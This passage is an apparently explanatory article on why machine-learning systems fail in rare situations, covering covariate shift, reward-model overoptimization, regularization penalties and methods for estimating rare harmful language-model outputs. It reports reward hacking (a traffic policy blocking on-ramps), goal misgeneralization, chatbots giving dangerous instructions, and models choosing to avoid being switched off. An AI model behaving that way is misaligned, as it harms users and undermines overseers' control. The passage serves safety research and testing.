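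Asthma attacks are not rare. In its explanations, the system mentioned the raised carbon dioxide that signals failing breathing, but argued that it did not prove an immediate emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few cases at the extremes of urgency, which would make this a form of tail misfit, but they did not test that explanation. The failure rate comes from two clinical scenarios, and the test required a single choice from four levels of urgency, so the system could not give the hedged advice that a real conversation might contain.

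Other tests have been more favourable. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how often three newer models recommended care that was too slow in high-risk respiratory cases, based on 50 responses from each model.

| Model | Advice not urgent enough | All warning signs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 78% |
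| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 68% |

In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to an emergency department. The British health service's rule-based symptom checker sent four and referred the fifth, an acute eye condition, to a nurse by telephone. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six language models recognised most of the emergencies, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies. Emergencies make up a far smaller share of cases in ordinary use, so a model that leaned towards sending people to hospital would raise many more false alarms there.

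Results from actual use agree with the favourable tests. According to the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, AI triage tools underrated the urgency of between 2% and 17.2% of cases, and no study attributed a serious adverse event to them. This is good evidence against frequent serious harm but weak evidence about rare harm, because the 17.2% rate came from only 877 assessments. Even if none of those had led to a serious event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about one in 300.

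## When a system's own choices lead it into rare situations

An error rate measured in actual use, such as the 2% to 17.2% reported for triage tools, holds only while the mix of cases stays the same. The mix can change because conditions change, as when a sheltered harbour becomes stormier, or because the system's own choices affect which situations it meets.

Suppose that a program predicts sailing times from past voyages, and a planner picks the route with the shortest predicted time. The predictions are exact for every route except a channel that ships used on one voyage in 10,000. The program predicts 5 hours for the channel, but the true time is 9. The fastest other route takes 6 hours. Averaged over past voyages, the program's error is 1.4 seconds. The planner now sends every ship through the channel, and the error is 4 hours each time.

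Storms occur regardless of how well the program handles them. But the planner chooses routes with short predicted travel times, and a prediction can be short either because the route is fast or because the program is wrong. Choosing the route with the shortest prediction therefore tends to favor routes whose travel times the program underestimates.

### Rare inputs that become common

In the channel example the density ratio is 10,000, because an input that made up one case in 10,000 now makes up every case. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the frequencies of inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same.

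Even a modest change in conditions can produce large density ratios in the tail. If daily temperatures follow a bell curve and the average rises by one standard deviation while the spread stays the same, the density ratio at z standard deviations above the old average is e^(z − 1/2). It is 12 at three standard deviations, 90 at five, and has no upper limit. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) reports that unlimited ratios are quite common, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) states that much existing theory assumes the ratio is either limited or known exactly.

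A large density ratio does little harm if the model class contains the true model. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, in this case, ordinary training on log loss with data from only the old conditions comes within a constant factor of the best any method can do. The error under the new conditions shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n training examples, and the proof doesn't require a limit on the density ratio.

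For example, suppose that a ferry crossing's delay is proportional to the wind speed, plus random noise, and that a program has to learn only the constant of proportionality. If the program is trained in winds of around 10 knots and then used in winds of 50 knots, the expected squared error in its predicted average delay is 25 times as large as at 10 knots. But four times as much data still cuts that error to a quarter, even if the training data contain no wind above 20 knots, because the form of the relationship is known and the same constant applies in light and strong winds.

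This result supports the view that large networks cope with rare cases, since Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to make most problems "approximately" well-specified. But the theorem assumes that the model class contains the truth exactly, and their worked examples are linear regression, logistic regression and phase retrieval rather than deep networks. If the ferry cannot dock above 40 knots, the true delay jumps there, and a straight line fitted to light winds will miss the jump however much data it has. The theorem leaves open whether a class that comes close to the truth does almost as well as one that contains it.

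### How a small misfit grows

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that it may do far worse. They study least squares, which picks the member of a class with the lowest average squared error on the training data. Their analysis uses two numbers:

- ε is the pointwise error of the best member of the class, so some predictor is within ε of the truth at every input.
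- C is the largest density ratio of any input.

With a class of |F| predictors and n examples, the average squared error of least squares in use is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

Cε² + C ln(|F|/δ)/n.

The right-hand term is estimation error, which vanishes as n grows. The left-hand term does not depend on n, and Amortila and colleagues call it *misspecification amplification* because the density ratio multiplies the error that comes from the class.

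A class with only two predictors shows how this happens. An "even" predictor is wrong by 0.05 on every input. A "patchy" predictor is wrong by 0.5 on 1% of training inputs and exactly right on the rest.

| Predictor | Average squared error in training | Average squared error if use concentrates on the 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Patchy | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

The two predictors have the same average squared error in training. If the patchy predictor's error on the 1% were 0.499 instead of 0.5, its average would be 0.00249, and least squares would choose it. When use concentrates on that 1%, the density ratio is 100 and the patchy predictor's average squared error is about 100 times the even predictor's.

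More data does not help, because a larger sample only measures the two averages more precisely, and the patchy predictor's true average is lower. Amortila and colleagues prove that whenever √C × ε is at most 1/2, there is a class of two predictors for which least squares, even with unlimited data, has an error as close as one likes to Cε². The example meets this condition, with √C × ε exactly 1/2.

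The class contains a good predictor, since the even predictor does equally well under any change of conditions. But averaging over the training data gives no reason to prefer it to the patchy predictor, which is also close to the truth on average. If the class contained only the patchy predictor, no method restricted to that class could avoid the larger error. Li and Teng's bound for approximate sequence predictors has the same form, with the density ratio multiplying the approximation error.

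### Reweighting the training data

If we know which inputs will become common, we can multiply each training example's loss by its density ratio, which is how common the input will be divided by how common it is in training. In the example, each case in the affected 1% gets a weight of 100 and every other case gets zero. The weighted average loss is then 0.0025 for the even predictor and 0.25 for the patchy one, so training picks the even one. Ge and colleagues show that this kind of weighting works when the model class does not contain the truth, provided the density ratio is bounded. When the class does contain the truth, weighting is less efficient than ordinary training because it discards information.

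Even with exact weights, this remedy can become unreliable. In the example, 10,000 training examples would be about as useful as 100. *TILT* (2026) tested weighting in a simulation with a network that could not represent the true function, using 1,024 labelled examples from the old conditions. As the new conditions moved further from the old ones, weighting with exact density ratios quickly got worse because the weights varied more. *TILT*'s proposed method, which also uses unlabelled examples from the new conditions, was more stable.

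Developers can get unlabelled examples of new conditions only after conditions have changed, or earlier if they can predict the change. A planner that searches for short predictions will move towards inputs the program gets wrong, and nobody knows in advance which inputs those are.

### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues propose a method that needs no information about the new conditions. They call it *disagreement-based regression*. It compares predictors in pairs and, for each pair, counts only the inputs on which the two differ by at least a threshold τ. In symbols, it picks the f that minimises

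max over g of (1/n) Σ W(x) [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²],

where W(x) is 1 if f and g differ by at least τ at input x, and 0 otherwise. Each predictor f thus gets a score from its toughest rival g.

With τ = 3ε = 0.15, the method picks the even predictor in the example. On 99% of inputs the two predictions differ by only 0.05, so those inputs do not count. The patchy predictor's many small advantages there no longer offset its large errors. On the remaining 1% the predictions differ by at least 0.45, and the patchy predictor's squared error is 0.2475 higher. Its score against the even predictor is therefore 0.01 × 0.2475, or about 0.0025, while the even predictor's score is zero.

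Amortila and colleagues prove that the method's average squared error in use is at most 17ε² plus an estimation term of the same form as before. The density ratio now multiplies only the estimation term, which shrinks with more data. For ε = 0.05, the error that remains is at most 0.0425, compared with 0.25 for least squares in the example. When the density ratio is below 17, the guarantee is no better than the error least squares achieves in the same construction.

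The method also limits how many training inputs can have large errors. With two predictors, ε = 0.05 and 10 million examples, the bound gives 95% confidence that errors of 0.2 or more affect at most about 0.06% of training inputs. This limit falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Least squares has no such guarantee, since the patchy predictor has errors of 0.5 on 1% of inputs at any sample size.

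The proof compares f with a predictor that must be close to the truth at every input. Where f differs from that predictor by less than 3ε, f is within 4ε of the truth, so the proof can safely ignore that input. Without such a predictor, agreement between two members of the class doesn't show that either is right. In the earlier harbour example, the program still has no wind reading, so the best pointwise member of its class, 50%, is wrong by 0.4 every morning. That makes 17ε² equal to 2.7, and the guarantee is empty because the squared error of a probability can never exceed 1.

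Amortila and colleagues say that the method also does not appear to be computationally tractable, because the filter W makes the function to be minimised discontinuous and gives it many local minima. They assume a finite class and a finite density ratio, so their theory does not cover inputs that never occurred in training. They also leave open how common and serious misspecification amplification is in real systems.

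### Learned rewards

The problem is most direct in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks nobody can write down the reward, so developers train a *reward model* to predict how people would judge each outcome. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that optimizing a learned reward changes the distribution on which that reward has to be accurate.

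A reward written by hand can fail in the same way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger flow of human drivers. The aim is to shorten journeys, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. But a policy that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so this situation barely affected the match between speed and journey times in ordinary traffic.

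Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call it an *error-regret mismatch* when a reward model has a low error on its training distribution but the policy that maximises it has high regret. They prove two results that seem to conflict:

- If the expected test error of the reward model is low enough, the regret is guaranteed to be low.
- For any fixed test error, however low, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

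What differs is which quantity is fixed first. In the guarantee, the data distribution is given and the required error depends on it. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, gives the threshold, which is proportional to the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action in the training data. For a system that makes a single choice and never has to look ahead, the test error must be below about

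(probability of the rarest choice) × (tolerated regret) / √2,

with error and regret both measured as shares of the full range of rewards. If the rarest answer has a probability of one in a million and the tolerated regret is 10%, the test error must be below about 0.00000007. Fluri and his co-authors show that this threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

In the negative result, the test error is fixed first, and one can then look for a data distribution in which some answers are rare enough. Suppose the test error is 1% and some harmful answer makes up less than 1% of the training data. A reward model can rate that answer as highly as the best one, be exactly right about everything else, and still have an error below 1%. A policy that always gives the harmful answer is then optimal by the reward model's ratings.

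Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful explanations in plain English, all with low ratings, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If there are more than 100 such writing styles, at least one must make up less than 1% of the data, however the developers collect it. Some tasks therefore have no training distribution that is safe at a given test error.

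This worst-case analysis shows that the test error does not rule out a bad reward model. It does not show that training would find one, and Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. He calls the results weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use. For training without any penalty, he and his co-authors derive an exact test of whether a distribution is safe, but computing it requires the true reward, which the reward model was supposed to replace. Assumptions about the shape of the reward can give better guarantees. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* bounds the regret of the resulting policy for a family of rewards with an upper limit, which excludes the most extreme overestimates.

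### Penalties for straying

Developers already try to prevent these failures with *regularization*, in this case a penalty for moving away from a reference policy whose behaviour they know. In RLHF the penalty is usually λ times the KL divergence from the chatbot's behaviour before RLHF.

Fluri and colleagues show that with regularization, a low enough test error guarantees that the trained policy beats the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already the best choice under the penalty. But for any fixed test error, some distributions still allow high regret. The high-regret result applies to RLHF whenever, for each prompt, the reference model gives a low enough probability to at least one bad answer. Fluri and colleagues expect real chatbots to meet this condition, because a language model puts most of its probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

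The size of the penalty explains part of the problem. Suppose a reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.05 over answers from the reference model. The table shows how wrong the model could be about one answer, and how large the penalty is for a policy that always gives that answer. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the square root of the χ² divergence, shown in the last column.

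| Probability of the answer under the reference model | Largest possible error of the reward model | KL penalty | √χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 1 in a million | 50 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while the possible error grows with the square root, so for rare enough answers the error can exceed the penalty at any fixed λ. The √χ² penalty grows as fast as the possible error. With λ = 1, an overestimate of 50 would outweigh the KL penalty of 13.8 but not the √χ² penalty of 1,000.

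Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If the stand-in reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [stand-in gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where each gain is measured over the reference policy and in standard deviations of the reward concerned. With r = 0.9, a policy that always gives the one-in-four answer is certain to be an improvement if its stand-in gain exceeds about 0.75 standard deviations. For the one-in-a-million answer, the stand-in gain would have to exceed 436.

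What the penalty measures also matters when a system makes many choices in a row. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step, so that their actions look almost identical, and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the situations a policy reaches, together with its actions there, rather than in its actions alone. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, and higher (less negative) is better.

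| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Stand-in reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| √χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference. With the √χ² penalty, the policies achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only about 11% in pandemic control. In a test of RLHF, the true reward was 16.37 for the reference model, 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the √χ² penalty. The difference between the last two rewards is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. These figures are for the best value of λ,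 and a developer who cannot observe the true reward would have trouble finding that value.

Sometimes no good value of λ exists. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in each of four small grid games: a safe one, one trained on a flawed reward and one trained on the true reward. It searched for a λ at which the penalised objective would rank the true-reward policy first. For one way of turning the learned values into actions, such a λ existed in all ten runs of one game and in no run of the other three. One of those three was a tomato-watering game, a kind of game in which Laidlaw and colleagues had reported a clear gain. The results may differ because the grid-game comparison ranked finished policies instead of training new ones under the penalty. Where no λ works, any penalty strong enough to rule out the flawed policy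 also rules out real improvements, since both lead to situations that the safe policy rarely reaches.

### Training for the worst group

A different response is to change what training minimises. In *distributionally robust optimization*, developers divide the training data into groups in advance and look for the weights θ that minimise

max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

In the two-predictor example, if one group is the affected 1% and the other is everything else, the worst-group error is 0.0025 for the even predictor and about 0.25 for the patchy one. The even predictor is therefore better under the new objective.

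If no member of the class is good on every group, the method has to accept worse results on one group to get better results on another. For the harbour, it would choose the program that gives 50% every day, and passengers would learn nothing from the forecast on 999 days out of 1,000.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group changes little once a large network fits all its training data. When the average training loss is close to zero, so is the loss on every group of reasonable size, leaving little to improve. The network still does badly on new examples from rare groups because what it learned from the few it was trained on does not carry over.

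Sagawa and colleagues got the objective to work by stopping the network from fitting the data so closely, either with a stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training early. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. These results are from 2019, on much smaller networks than today's. The method also protects only the groups that someone thought to define. Amortila and colleagues note that robust methods of this kind need more data as the set of possible changes grows, and that without prior knowledge of the changes they guarantee nothing useful.

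By 2025 researchers were also applying worst-case objectives to reinforcement learning, using regret instead of loss. The choice between the two matters when some groups are harder to predict than others. Suppose the chance of cancellation in a gale is 50% instead of 90%. Even a perfect forecaster would then have an average loss of 0.69 nats on gale mornings, and minimising the worst-group loss would again lead the harbour program to give 50% every day. Minimising the worst regret, or excess loss over a perfect forecaster, would lead it to give about 28%, with an excess of about 0.10 nats on either kind of morning.

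*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies policies that learn to pursue a stand-in goal because it matched the intended goal in nearly all training situations. It proves that a policy can be almost optimal on average and still pursue the wrong goal in situations where the two goals differ, whereas a policy whose worst-case regret is almost as low as possible cannot. In a simulator, developers can generate more of the situations in which regret is high, so they aren't limited to a fixed set of examples, which is what made the method fail in Sagawa and colleagues' networks. The guarantee is still limited to the situations that the simulator can produce and the regret that the developers can measure.

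### Correction by continued training

The strongest reply to all these results is that systems can keep learning after people start using them. If the planner sends every ship through the slow channel, every voyage produces evidence that the channel takes 9 hours. Once the rare input is common in the data as well as in use, the density ratio falls towards 1 and the amplification disappears.

The two-predictor example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose that, after a million training examples, least squares has chosen the patchy predictor because its mean squared error is 0.00249 and the other's is 0.0025. If use then concentrates on the affected 1% and the new cases join the training data, about 41 of them are enough to reverse the choice, ignoring noise. Optimization even helps here, because it steers the system towards its overoptimistic errors, which produces the data that corrects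 them.

Such corrections have to happen separately in each rare situation unless the system can generalise between them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) simulated a policy that keeps learning from what people reward in different situations. After 20,000 rounds, its average regret was about a fifteenth of the lowest that a fixed, simple linear policy could reach. But in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward carrying out the task, one simulated learner still carried it out more often than the best fixed policy. After J encounters with such a situation, the learner's chance of getting it wrong is 1/(J + 2), which is a half on the first encounter, 8% after ten and 1% after a hundred. This adds up to about four mistakes over the first hundred encounters.

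Making four mistakes while learning is acceptable if each one wastes a few minutes, but not if the first one sinks the ship. A fleet is in a better position, since the program that steers the other ferries can learn from the loss of one. But this works only if the ships meet the danger one after another. When every ship runs the same program in the same storm, they all make the mistake before any of them can learn from it. Learning from a mistake also fails if the mistake destroys what is needed to correct it, such as the records that would have shown what went wrong.

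Fresh data helps only if it also reveals the error. A completed voyage shows how long it took, but a chatbot's answer does not show whether a person would approve of it, so developers have to collect new human judgments of the answers that the chatbot now gives. Continuing to train on the same reward model only reinforces that model's mistakes. After developers correct one harmful style of answer, further optimization may lead to another that the reward model overrates, and Fluri's argument suggests that there could be many. Errors in the pessimistic direction may never be discovered, because the planner avoids any channel that the program wrongly predicts to be slow.

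Finally, if the class does not contain the true function, continued training can make a system worse. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) simulates a learner that repeatedly sees a number x between 0 and 1 and chooses one of two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Action B always gives 0.5. The learner assumes that each action's reward is a straight-line function of x. The best straight line for A crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5, exactly where the better action changes. After a few hundred observations, the learner had found roughly this line and chose almost perfectly.

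From then on, however, it tried A mostly for values of x above 0.5, where A's reward is always 1. These data pulled the line for A up towards a constant reward of 1, and the learner began to choose A where its reward is 0. Its regret per round first fell and then rose. A learner that fitted its line only to data from perfect choices would predict that A is always better, and would lose 0.25 per round on average. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also construct cases in which an arbitrarily small misfit makes a standard learner confident in a bad policy.

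Their remedy is to choose actions at random in a share of rounds and to require that the learner's model always fit those rounds nearly as well as any member of the class could. The model then stays close to the best straight line, and the lasting regret depends on how far that line is from the truth. Random choices do little harm when a website is recommending articles. On a ferry, some of them would mean sailing into a gale, so the data needed to keep the program's predictions about gales accurate has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator or the records of ships caught in gales.

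## How rare errors can be found by testing

A ferry company has to test how its program behaves in a gale before one comes, because finding out during the gale is too late. The simplest test is to draw random cases from the mix that the system will meet in use and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is usually zero, so a count of zero is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

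### The rule of three

Suppose that each use fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. To show that a billion uses will bring no more than about one failure, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure. The limit of one in 300 on serious events in AI triage comes from the same rule (3/877).

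*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

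A good fleet could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half that of human drivers, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Safer cars would need more miles, because their deaths would be less frequent. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only about 4 million miles without one.

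The calculation also assumes that the risk per mile stays constant, but developers would change the software many times over 12.5 years, and strictly speaking each change restarts the count. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, complains that the work overlooks two aerospace studies from almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman called the work dated because others have explored the limits of such calculations at length.

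Testers need far fewer tests if they know which situations to test. Three thousand random mornings in the harbour contain about three gales. If the program passed 300 tests in gales, its failure rate in gales would be at most 1%. Because a gale comes on one morning in a thousand, such failures would then affect at most one morning in 100,000. Random testing would need 300,000 mornings without a failure to show the same thing. The program must also pass on ordinary mornings, or the forecaster's dilemma returns and a program that always predicts cancellation gets a perfect score. Several recent methods for language models also test where failures are common and then correct for how rare those situations are.

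### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result also discards information. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model will almost certainly pass a single test on a query whose elicitation probability is 0.1% or 0.0001%, but the first query is 1,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour.

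Their method forecasts how bad the worst query will be when there are many more queries than in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what one should expect of the worst of n queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k),

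where c and k are constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it.

In an invented example, 1,000 queries are tested, and one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% while one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. If Q is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q by 0.75.

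| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 29% | Forecast |

The same line gives the chance that at least one of n queries will produce the behaviour. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce it. For example, if 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

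Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models from Anthropic's Claude family. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for making it. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were that close.

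The forecasts based on the tail were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude over all settings, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by one order of magnitude or less, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the tail. For safety, this difference in how often the forecasts were too low may matter more than the average error.

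Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because a single pass through the model is enough to calculate it. Other wordings of the same answer did not count. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a telltale keyword. Three times out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The method also worked for a less hostile kind of input, 100,000 descriptions of the job an AI assistant is to do. It forecast how likely the worst description was to make the model choose, for example, to avoid being switched off, and the forecasts were wrong by an average of 5 percentage points.

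Nobody has checked such forecasts over the range that matters most, from 1,000 queries to a billion, which is a millionfold increase. The deployments in the study were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, because a billion queries is only a little further along a logarithmic axis. They also assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and concede that people who want to misuse a model may adapt to it. The forecast also depends on which queries happened to be in the test, because it uses only ten points.

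The line may not hold for queries rarer than those tested. Suppose that one query in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten highest scores come only from other queries. In the invented example above, the forecast for the worst of a million queries would still be 5.4%, but the true value would be 100%.

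### Sampling from a less careful model

To extend the tail, testers need the elicitation probability of each query, and measuring it by sampling is slow. If the probability is one in 10,000, then 10,000 answers contain one harmful answer on average and often none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much testing with few samples can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. They recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

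| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the middle column but not in the last one. Angell and colleagues name the judge, a model that decides which answers count as harmful, as a possible source of error. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge usually makes such mistakes less often than that.

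To avoid most of the sampling, they use *importance sampling*, which works like the 300 gale tests. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then give each answer a weight to correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x), summed over the sampled answers,

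where h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the original model gives one particular harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered model gives it one time in five. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would find nothing 95% of the time.

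*Activation steering* creates the altered model by adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal state as it generates text. Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but they are less like those the original model would give, so the weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the steered model with the original, switch to the original after the first few words, and search for the combination that gives the least noisy estimate.

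They report that this matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The evidence for the rarest cases is weak because they compared it with 10,000 plain samples, and a single harmful answer among 10,000 could come from a true probability anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. They also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers.

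Importance sampling gives the right estimate on average, but it can go wrong without warning. If the original model has two ways of misbehaving and steering makes only one of them more common, a few hundred samples will probably contain only that one, and the estimate will be too low. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

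Their estimates varied greatly with the wording of a request. They had a model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the target. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million, but for one of its paraphrases it was 28%. A test that uses a single wording of each request can therefore be off by many orders of magnitude in estimating how often users will get harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and their predictions were close. However, a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides, which makes prediction easier.

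### Walking towards the tail

Physicists have long used methods for estimating the chances of events too rare to simulate directly, such as certain changes in molecules. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often its stories are very hard to read according to a standard readability formula.

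Their procedure starts with a finished story, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours harder text. Repeated many times, this produces stories with probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(−λφ(x)),

where p(x) is the model's own probability for story x, φ(x) is its readability score and λ sets the strength of the preference. With λ = −1, a story that scores five points higher gets about 148 times as much extra weight. Since the size of this preference is known, one can divide it out again, and combining runs with different values of λ gives the whole distribution, including its tails.

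Dorman and colleagues used about 420 million tokens on this procedure and the same number on plain sampling. Plain sampling produced no examples of many of the extreme scores, while the new method gave estimates orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could reach. They do not give one overall figure for how much sampling the method saves. In the extreme tail, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by almost their full size, so Dorman and colleagues trust them only to about the right order of magnitude.

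The procedure needs the model's output but not its weights, so researchers can use it on commercial models that they can access only through a public interface. It also returns the rare texts themselves. Many of the hardest stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave them a surprisingly high probability although nothing like them occurs in ordinary children's stories. The procedure found these stories without anyone asking about repetition, so a tester does not need to foresee every detail of a failure.

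But readability is an easy property to follow, because a story can become slightly harder to read at each step. Most failures that matter either happen or do not, so the search has no gradual progress to follow until it has already found one. Dorman and colleagues say that such cases need a smooth substitute measure, such as a model's score for how close an answer is to being harmful. A poor substitute would lead the search to the wrong texts.

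### Estimating one chance in a billion

In these two studies the randomness is in the model's answers, whereas in *low-probability estimation* it is in the inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) start with a model and an exactly specified distribution of inputs, and try to estimate how often the output will have a property that is too rare to find by random sampling. They studied this problem because a change in the inputs can make rare failures common.

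In their test case, the model always outputs its most likely next token, and the rare event is that it outputs one particular token. They built inputs from randomly drawn tokens and ran 4.3 billion of these inputs through models with one, two and four layers to measure the true probabilities. The estimators were not given these probabilities.

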